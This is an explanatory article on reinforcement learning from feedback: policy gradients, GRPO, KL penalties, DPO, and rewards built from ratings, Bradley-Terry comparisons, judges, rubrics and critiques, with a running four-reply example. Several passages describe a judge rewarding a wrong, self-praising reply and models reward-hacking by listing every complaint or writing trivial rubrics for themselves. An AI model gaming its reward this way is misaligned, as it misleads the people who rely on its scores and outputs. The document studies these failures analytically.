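# Training a policy on ratings and critiques with small reinforcement learners and contrastive losses

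## From feedback to a number to a changed policy

Learning from feedback is a group of machine-learning methods that change how an agent behaves by scoring what it does. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a robot arm's controller, a program that plays a video game or a language model that writes replies. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action or reply in a given situation. A person or another model judges a piece of the agent's behaviour by giving it a mark out of ten, choosing between two attempts or writing a critique. A further step converts this judgement into a single number, called a scalar reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more probable.

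*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the same loop for language models. The model produces an output, a reward model evaluates it, and a learning strategy uses the evaluation to update the model. Wu uses "reward model" broadly to include even hand-written rules. The narrower, more common meaning is a model trained on feedback to predict a scalar reward.

Turning feedback into a number lets a reward model stand in for the user, who then no longer has to comment on every action. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use this approach to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The learning algorithm has to identify which earlier actions led to a good outcome. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. However, the update depends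 only on the number, so it treats a reply marked 0.6 for leaving something out the same as one marked 0.6 for rudeness.

People first gave this kind of feedback to small agents. Leike and colleagues list experiments, the earliest from 2009, in which humans supplied scores, estimates of value or preferences between whole runs of behaviour. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers extended the approach to language models. They trained reward models on human comparisons and applied them to text continuation and summarization, and later to instruction following (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). Human labels are expensive, so developers then turned to judges, language models that score another model's outputs, often against a written rubric. For mathematics and code, simple rules can check the answer.

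### Four replies to one request

In a small invented example of the arithmetic, an agent receives one request and has four possible replies. The starting policy (the policy before training) gives each reply a probability, and a judge gives it a score.

| Reply | Description | Starting probability | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and complete | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
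| B | Correct but incomplete | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | Wrong but fluent | 0.28 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| D | Wrong and self-praising | 0.02 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The judge's score is the scalar reward. The true quality column is only for the reader, as training has no access to it. Weighted by the starting probabilities, the average score is 0.612 and the average true quality is 0.54.

The judge ranks A, B and C correctly. Its only gross mistake is on D, which the starting policy produces once in fifty replies. Someone who checked the judge on a hundred sampled replies would see D about twice.

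### The policy gradient

Write $x$ for the situation, $y$ for the reply, $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and $r(x,y)$ for the reward. The quantity to increase is the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

A language model has far too many possible replies for anyone to carry out this sum, or to differentiate it term by term. The way round is an identity from calculus, $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Putting it into the gradient of $J$ gives

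$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies that the policy produces, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples. We sample a reply, obtain its reward, and shift the parameters in the direction that makes the reply more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward. The formula doesn't require the derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a number that a person types in.

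In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. All four scores in the example are positive, so the rule makes any sampled reply more probable, C included, and only over many samples do the larger rewards win out. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the sampled reply:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The baseline doesn't change the average update, because $\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$. Williams (1992) named the rule REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which studied networks of randomly firing units that all receive the same scalar signal. Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.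 The proof provided no basis for preferring one baseline to another, and Williams reported only a general belief that comparing each reward with an estimate built from past rewards works better. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) set out the approach for policies with their own function approximator, separate from any estimate of value.

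A natural baseline is the policy's average reward in the situation, $V(x)$. Subtracting it from a reply's reward gives the advantage, which is how much better the reply is than the policy's average there. With $V=0.612$, the advantages in the example are +0.188 for A, −0.012 for B, −0.212 for C and +0.388 for D.

D has the largest advantage but little effect at first, because a reply contributes to the update only when the policy samples it, and it rarely samples D. Suppose each reply has its own adjustable logit, a raw score that a softmax turns into a probability. The average step on each logit is then proportional to probability times advantage, or +0.056 for A, −0.005 for B, −0.059 for C and +0.008 for D. While D is rare, it gains slowly, so early training moves probability mainly from C to A, and true quality rises along with the score.

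A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The log-probability of the reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same gradient applies. The reward usually arrives only at the end. To credit individual tokens, many systems train a value function, or critic, that predicts the remaining reward from a partial reply. The advantage of a token is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the critic's targets typically come from the current policy's runs and change as the policy changes.

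The gradient is an average over replies from the current policy $\pi_\theta$, and data sampled from that policy are called on-policy. After one update, the replies already collected come from a slightly different policy. Training can still reuse them by weighting each reply by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but as Shen and colleagues explain, these ratios become extreme when the two policies diverge, which makes the estimate unreliable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in the early work on language models, clips the ratio to a range around 1, so that a reply gives no incentive to move its probability further in the same direction once the ratio is beyond that range.

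### GRPO: a baseline from the group

A critic for a large language model is usually about as large as the policy, and training it takes a corresponding share of memory and computing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without one. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ replies. The average reward of the group serves as the baseline, and in the original form the result is then divided by the group's standard deviation:

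$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in reply $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The rest resembles PPO. With $\rho_i$ for the ratio of the new to the old probability of reply $i$, the version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which treats each reply as a unit, maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

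minus a penalty for distance from a reference policy.

Take a group in which each of the four example replies appears once. The mean score is 0.7, and the deviations from it are 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. (Dividing by $G$, as Shen and colleagues do; software that divides by $G-1$ gives 0.258 and slightly smaller advantages.)

| Reply | Score minus mean | Advantage from the judge's score | Advantage from true quality |
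|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.45 | 0.47 |
| C | −0.3 | −1.34 | −0.94 |
| D | 0.3 | 1.34 | −0.94 |

The last column applies the same formula to true quality. The judge's one large error, its score for D, changed the signs for both D and B. D should become less probable, but it receives three times as much credit as A and becomes more probable. B becomes less probable even though its true quality is above the group's average, because D's score raised the average score.

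Four draws from the starting policy produce such a group, with one of each reply, only about 1.6% of the time. The most likely draw, at 16%, is one A, two Bs and one C, with advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are the advantages a designer would want. About 92% of groups of four contain no D. Larger groups make the average steadier and include rare replies more often. With 64 samples per prompt, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, D would appear in 73% of groups.

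Subtracting the group mean keeps the average update direction correct, even though the mean includes the reply under evaluation and Williams's proof requires a baseline independent of that reply. This is because subtracting the full mean is equivalent to subtracting the mean of the other replies and then multiplying the result by $(G-1)/G$.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences between scores. Suppose four replies score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71. The last gets an advantage of 1.73, more than D gets above, though the difference of 0.01 may be only noise in the judge's scores. If all four scores are equal, the formula gives 0/0, so implementations add a small constant or skip the group, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Shen and colleagues describe a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that has noisier gradients but drops both this division and an averaging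 over reply length that favours long wrong answers.

In its original test, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set, using about 144,000 training questions. These gains are measured against the same model before reinforcement learning, so they support the whole procedure but do not isolate the effect of the group baseline. The run made only one update per round of sampling, so the data were always on-policy, the ratios $\rho_i$ were equal to 1, and clipping had no effect.

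### The price of leaving the starting policy

Expected reward alone has a blunt optimum: put all probability on the reply with the highest score, whatever the starting policy thought of it. Training therefore usually charges for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The standard charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

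which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With a weight $\alpha>0$, called the temperature, the KL-regularized objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Many papers write $\beta$ for this $\alpha$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety when the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

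The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/α).

The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, a point that Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, makes the basis of a whole set of results. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

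$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the objective. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, and for any policy $\pi$ the objective equals

$$\alpha\log Z(x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, then setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. Dymetman traces the result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

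For any two replies, the formula multiplies their starting odds by the exponential of their reward difference divided by $\alpha$. A difference of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and a difference of $3\alpha$ by about 20. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. A large $\alpha$ keeps the policy close to where it started. Lowering $\alpha$ strengthens the optimization until, as $\alpha$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-reward reply with a nonzero starting probability, which is D in the example.

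Only the ratio of reward to $\alpha$ matters, so a value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. GRPO changes that scale separately for each group, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04. In the group with one of each reply, where the standard deviation is 0.224, this is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of about 0.009 on the judge's scale. In a group with half the spread, it would be half that.

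The choice of reference matters as well. An iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round. If the reward stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, $k$ rounds at temperature $\alpha$ would end exactly where a single round at $\alpha/k$ ends. Ten cautious rounds can add up to one reckless one. (The variant also retrains its reward model between rounds, which breaks the exact equivalence.)

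### Two ways to make the update

Computing the best policy from its formula is impractical for a language model because the formula includes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible reply, which takes too much compute even to estimate. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by repeatedly sampling replies, scoring them, and taking a policy-gradient step that includes the KL penalty.

A contrastive loss goes another way. It takes examples that somebody has already compared and raises the score of the better relative to the worse. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this can train the policy directly. In the expression for the reward above, the troublesome term $\alpha\log Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between two of them. What is left involves only the probabilities of the two replies under the policy and the starting policy, and an ordinary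 classification loss can fit these to the recorded preferences. No separate reward model is necessary. If a person prefers A to C, the loss raises the log-probability of A relative to that of C. (The name can mislead, because ordinary reward models also learn from a contrastive loss on pairs. There the loss changes the scores of a separate model, and the policy changes later, by reinforcement learning.)

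The contrastive route is simpler and takes less compute, since it samples nothing during training. It also has less information to learn from, because a preference for A over C records their order but not the size of the gap, although some contrastive losses do take numerical rewards. The data also stay fixed during training. In the procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs come from the starting policy, so about 4% of pairs in the example would contain D, however much the policy changed.

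Reinforcement learning samples its training data from the current policy, so if D becomes more probable, training samples it more often and scores it again each time. A judge that scored D correctly would quickly make it less probable again, but the judge in the table gives it 1.0 every time, so the new scores don't correct the error.

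## Turning a rating, a comparison or a critique into a reward

In the example, the judge's scores were given. A real run needs a score for every reply the policy samples. *DeepSeekMath* sampled about nine million, too many for people to score, so a reward model or a judge has to do it instead.

### Ratings

A rating can serve as the reward directly, so if someone watches the agent and types a 7, the policy gradient uses the 7. But people use scales differently. Suppose one person would rate the replies to a prompt between 5 and 9, and another would rate the same replies between 2 and 6. The three-point gap does no harm if either of them rates the whole group, because subtracting the group's average removes it. If they split the group, the gap stays in the advantages, and the policy learns partly from who rated which reply.

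A reward model trained by least squares to predict ratings can score behaviour that nobody has rated. Least squares treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not intend. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this assumption by treating ratings as classes, such as bad, fair and good. People rate short clips of behaviour, called segments. A reward predictor $\hat r(s,a)$ then learns to assign a number to each action $a$ in situation $s$, so that each segment's total places it in the class people chose.

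*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each segment $\tau$, add up the predicted rewards, $\hat R(\tau)=\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)$, and rescale the totals so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the rescaled total $\tilde R(\tau)$. Then place boundaries $0=\bar R_0\le\bar R_1\le\dots\le\bar R_n=1$ so that each interval holds as many segments as people put in that class. The predicted probability that a person puts the segment in class $i$ is

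$$Q_\tau(i)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-k(\tilde R(\tau)-\bar R_i)(\tilde R(\tau)-\bar R_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(-k(\tilde R(\tau)-\bar R_j)(\tilde R(\tau)-\bar R_{j+1})\big)}$$

where $k>0$ controls how sharply the classes separate. The product of the two brackets is negative only when the total lies inside the interval, so the minus sign makes that class the most probable. (The version in *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark suite for learning from human feedback, has no $k$ and lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would make the right class the least probable.) Training minimizes the multi-class cross-entropy

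$$L=-\sum_\tau\sum_i\mu_\tau(i)\log Q_\tau(i)$$

with $\mu_\tau(i)=1$ for the class the person chose and 0 for the others.

Each of the four replies can be treated as a segment with one action. If people call A good, B fair, and C and D bad, then 30% of the starting policy's replies are bad, 40% are fair and 30% are good. The boundaries divide the predicted totals in the same shares, say at 0.35 and 0.70. With $k=20$, a reply with a total of 0.80 gets probabilities of about 0.04% for bad, 21% for fair and 79% for good. With $k=1$, the probabilities would be 26%, 36% and 38%, which are too close together to be a useful prediction.

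*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes, although a 3 should count as closer to a 4 than to a 1. This objection is weaker here than it seems, because the class probabilities come from positions on a single line. In the example, the loss is 0.24 if the person chose good, 1.54 for fair and 7.84 for bad, so the loss for an error of two classes is about five times the loss for an error of one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also starts from rated behaviour but, as its title indicates, fits a squared error on rankings.

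### Comparisons

In a comparison, the rater says only which of two replies to the same prompt is better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952 and assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 7 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 21 to 1.

Pick any one reply to the prompt as a reference, and define the reward of every other reply as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer it to the reference. By the chain assumption, the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ are the odds of $y_1$ over the reference divided by the odds of $y_2$ over the reference. Taking logarithms,

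$$\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)}=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Solving for the probability gives the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

With C as the reference, the odds above give rewards of 0 for C, 1.95 for B and 3.04 for A.

A reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ learns these scores by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, write $\Delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)$. The loss and its gradient are

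$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \nabla_\phi\ell=-\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is contrastive because a gradient descent step raises the preferred reply's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 when the model scores A and C equally. When A's score is 3.04 above C's, the factor is only 0.045, so the pair has little further influence on training.

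The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to $r(x,y)$ leaves the loss unchanged because $c(x)$ cancels from $\Delta$. Scores of 0, 1.95 and 3.04 fit the choices exactly as well as 100, 101.95 and 103.04. Adding $c(x)$ doesn't change the optimal policy either. But a developer who discards every training example with a reward below 1, or who compares the average reward on medical questions with that on cooking questions, relies on offsets that the comparisons don't determine. These offsets depend on the network's initialization and on how it generalizes between prompts.

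A gap of 1 between two replies' scores means odds of 2.72 to 1 that people choose the higher-scored reply. The gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer that reply, not how much better it is. If everyone prefers the reply with one fewer typing error, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and only limited training or regularization keeps it finite. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality, since someone who has to choose between two wrong replies will still pick one. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

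### Reading a number from a judge

A judge can score a reply without anyone fitting a reward model first. The cheapest way is to ask it a yes/no question, such as whether the reply is correct and complete, and to read its scores for the next token instead of the word it writes. Let $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ be the logits for the two answers. Restricting the softmax to these two gives

$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})$$

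So the difference between the two token scores is the log-odds of "yes". The judge's probability of 0.8 for A corresponds to a difference of 1.39, its 0.6 for B to 0.41, and its 0.4 for C to −0.41. For D, any difference above about 2.94 gives a probability that rounds to 1.0.

The designer can use either $p$ or the difference as the reward, and the choice affects training because the difference stretches the ends of the scale. Measured in $p$, D's lead over A is half as large as A's lead over C. Measured in log-odds it is at least 87% as large, and it grows without limit as the judge becomes more certain of its mistake. (Neither version guarantees that 80% of the replies scored 0.8 are correct. That is a matter of calibration, which has its own section.)

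If a judge grades responses from 1 to 5 and the reward is the digit it writes, only five rewards are possible. The responses in a group will then often all get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group. Weighting each grade by its token probability gives a finer-grained reward, the expected grade $\sum_{g=1}^{5}g\,p(g)$. If the judge puts 5% on a 2, 15% on a 3, 55% on a 4 and 25% on a 5, the expected grade is 4.0, or 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected grade can't distinguish a confident 3 from an even split between 1 and 5, since both average to 3.

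Both readouts score each reply on its own, so scores can be compared across prompts, provided the judge applies the same standard to easy and hard questions.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question with a list of criteria. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that search for evidence and write research reports, has a judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and rescales the mark to a number $s_c$ between 0 and 1. With an importance weight $w_c$ for each criterion $c$, the reward is

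$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y)=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,s_c(y)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The judge's scores in the running example could have come from a rubric that gives correctness and completeness a weight of 2 each and fluency a weight of 1:

| Reply | Correctness (0–4) | Completeness (0–4) | Fluency (0–4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

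The judge marks C as wrong, and C still collects 0.4 for fluency and partial completeness. A weighted mean always permits this kind of trade. If a wrong answer should be worth nothing whatever its other merits, the designer has to make correctness a condition for any reward at all. The problem returns one level up in *DEEPRUBRIC*, where the rubric reward makes up only half of the total. Format and citation quality contribute 0.2 each and tool use 0.1, so if each part runs from 0 to 1, a report that fails every criterion of content can still earn 0.5. (How much the separate marks could teach the policy, if training kept them apart, is the subject of the next section.)

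Someone also has to write the criteria, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a separate rubric for each question. The researchers trained the same report-writing agent with rubrics from four sources. Rubrics from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave better results on every dimension of one benchmark than general rubrics written by people, rubrics written by GPT-5, or rubrics from a model trained only by imitation. Question-specific rubrics fit their questions better, but they make scores harder to compare, since 0.7 on one rubric may not mean the same as 0.7 on another.

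A rubric may also work well only at a particular stage of training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights as the policy changes. On HealthBench-Hard, a test on difficult health questions, this raised accuracy from a baseline of 8.83 to 13.02. When the researchers trained a new policy on the final rubric from the start, accuracy reached only 9.04, or 5.0% of the gain. On MMOral-OPG, a test on dental X-rays, the final rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain. The researchers suggest that the revisions follow the policy's current errors, so criteria that help late in training give a different signal at the beginning. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they come from only two tests and don't rule out other causes.

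Letting the policy write its own rubric takes even fewer resources, but the policy can then earn a high reward by setting itself a few trivial criteria. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and therefore also scores the answer against an outside rubric.

### Writing the critique before the score

A critique can also improve a reward without a list of criteria. The simplest way is to give the critique to the reward model as extra input. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, note that reward models quickly overfit to superficial features of their training data. They had language models write critiques of instruction following, correctness and style, and added these to the reward models' input during training. High-quality critiques improved the accuracy and data efficiency of reward models built on several pretrained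 models.

Critic-RM and CLoud, both from 2024, write the critique themselves. Where a standard Bradley-Terry model returns only a score, these return a critique $c$ together with one. The score depends on the critique, so an error that the critique has named can lower it, and averaging over several sampled critiques makes the result steadier:

$$r(x,y)\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m r(x,y,c_j)$$

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes both as generative reward models and says their critiques are mostly a by-product of scoring, with little use for revision. To train its own critic, the paper has a second model revise its solution according to the critique, runs the revised code in a sandbox, and uses the outcome as the critic's reward. This method requires tasks that a program can check, but no human critiques.

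Generative reward models that compare two replies usually learn in a simpler way. The model writes an assessment, names the better reply, and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The gain over plain scoring is not automatic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models of both kinds on seven test sets of human preferences:

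| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, score only | 8 billion | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Reward, score only | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM, score only | 70 billion | 71.8% |
| RM-R1, writes an assessment | 7 billion | 57.6% |
| RRM, writes an assessment | 7 billion | 59.0% |
| RM-R1, writes an assessment | 32 billion | 70.4% |
| RRM, writes an assessment | 32 billion | 70.1% |

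The small models do much better when they only give a score. The models that write gain more from size, and at 32 billion parameters they come close to a score-only model more than twice as large. The rows also differ in base model and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing.

### A right verdict from a wrong critique

Wang and colleagues suspected that rewarding correct verdicts was part of the problem. A comparison has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is rewarded half the time, and training reinforces whatever assessment came before the lucky guess. This rarely happens with mathematics problems, because few invalid derivations end in the right number. In one of their examples, the judge compares two answers to a question about the causes of the French Revolution. It correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is that both are factually accurate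 and the first is better structured. The human critic wrote that the second contains historical errors.

To measure how often this happens, they compared judges' critiques with the human-written ones in the validation set of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Such mismatches were very rare on mathematics problems. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

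In these figures, whether a critique counts as "flawed" depends on its overlap with the human annotator's critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the core arguments from both and measured the overlap, so a valid point that the annotator did not make counts against the judge. This measure agreed with the researchers' own labels on 45 of 49 samples (92%), but with so few samples the true agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 81% and 97%. The percentages are therefore rough, though the measure would have to be much less accurate to account for a mismatch of a quarter or more.

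GPT-5 mini was far better at judging whether a critique was correct when it had the human critique to compare against. Asked outright, it agreed with the labels on 24 of the 49 samples, no better than chance, while the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 36. With the human critique, GPT-5 mini agreed on 42, and the researchers chose it to supply the reward.

The overlap measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's core points that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's core points that the judge found). If the human made two points and the judge made three, including both of those, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Recall alone tended to lead to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise it by listing every conceivable complaint. The critique earns $R_{\text{process}}=1$ if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and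 the full reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the output has an invalid format}\\0&\text{if the verdict is wrong}\\1+\lambda R_{\text{process}}&\text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

Because training uses GRPO, the extra term can have a large effect even when $\lambda$ is small. When all the sampled verdicts in a group are right, a reward for the verdict alone is the same for every sample, so the policy learns nothing from the group. With the extra term, a group of four in which two critiques pass has rewards of 1, 1, $1+\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1 however small $\lambda$ is.

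Few datasets contain human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward where they are missing. MetaRM is trained with squared error on the HelpSteer3 examples, and at each training step it is updated on the judge's new output before it scores the remaining data. Without these updates, its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed. Omitting MetaRM and giving the critique bonus only on data with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals from the two parts of the data.

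The full training set had 164,000 preference pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, the paper reports an average accuracy of 64.8% over the seven test sets, against 61.6% for the same training without the critique term. But the seven scores in its own table average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The critique term still improved accuracy on all seven sets. After the correction, the advantage of training MetaRM only on data with human critiques, instead of adding data that has only verdicts, shrinks to 0.1 points. The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, above the 70-billion-parameter score-only model, while the 7-billion-parameter judge scored below the score-only models of about its size.

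Agreement with human preferences is only an indirect test of a reward, so the researchers also trained a policy with each version of the 7-billion-parameter judge, for 100 steps of GRPO. The judge compares pairs and doesn't score single replies, so they obtained scores by running the replies to each prompt through a double-elimination tournament. The policy trained with the critique-aware judge won 52.3% of comparisons with its rival and lost 39.4%, averaged over four large language models acting as referees. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro to under 6 with Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.5. The critique-aware policy's replies were shorter than its rival's, so judges' usual preference for longer replies can't explain the wins. The extra scoring lengthened each step of training the judge by about a quarter, from 156 to 196 seconds.

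### What DeepSeek and Moonshot use now

Technical reports from two Chinese developers of open models show which of these methods have been used in the largest training runs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses simple rules and test cases wherever they can check an answer. For everything else, DeepSeek has abandoned reward models that only return a score. It collects training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scores "highly robust" and requires only a small and varied set of human annotations, but reports no measurements to support either claim. Using the policy as its own judge also removes an independent check, since the model may miss the same errors when judging that it can't recognize in its own replies.

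DeepSeek uses these rewards to train separate specialists with GRPO, for example in mathematics or coding. It then trains a single model for release to match the output probabilities of more than ten of these specialists on text that this model generates, a method called on-policy distillation. This step replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. The rewards affect the released model only indirectly, but it can still learn by imitation what a faulty reward taught a specialist.

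Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports reinforcement learning across general, coding and agentic tasks (those done in several steps with tools). Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe nine specialists, divided by domain and by how long the model reasons, which Moonshot likewise merged by on-policy distillation. Neither account specifies the form of the rewards. More is public about the previous model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own outputs under a rubric, according to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The rubric covered general values, such as clarity, and fixed prohibitions, including ones against opening with praise and justifying the answer. Such a prohibition would count against a reply like D. Moonshot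 used results on tasks with checkable answers to update K2's judging, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to tasks without them.

### The choices side by side

The costs in the table are relative, and "comparable" means that the same score stands for about the same quality on two different prompts.

| Source of the reward | Cost | Labels needed | Comparable across prompts | Known weaknesses |
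|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating used directly | A person's time for every sampled reply | The ratings themselves | Yes, if raters share a standard | Raters use the scale differently |
| Reward model fitted to rating classes | Human ratings once, then cheap scoring | Rated segments | Roughly, if raters share a standard | Few classes; depends on the boundaries and on $k$ |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Human choices once, then cheap scoring | Pairs with a preferred reply | No, each prompt has an arbitrary offset | No absolute level; gaps reflect agreement, not size |
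| Yes/no question to a judge | One short judge call per reply | None | Only if the judge keeps one standard | Log-odds magnify confident mistakes |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | One short judge call per reply | None | Only if the judge keeps one standard | Ties; the average hides uncertainty |
| Rubric | A mark for every criterion, plus writing the rubric | Criteria and weights | Better with a shared rubric than with one per prompt | Minor merits offset major faults; criteria go out of date or become trivial |
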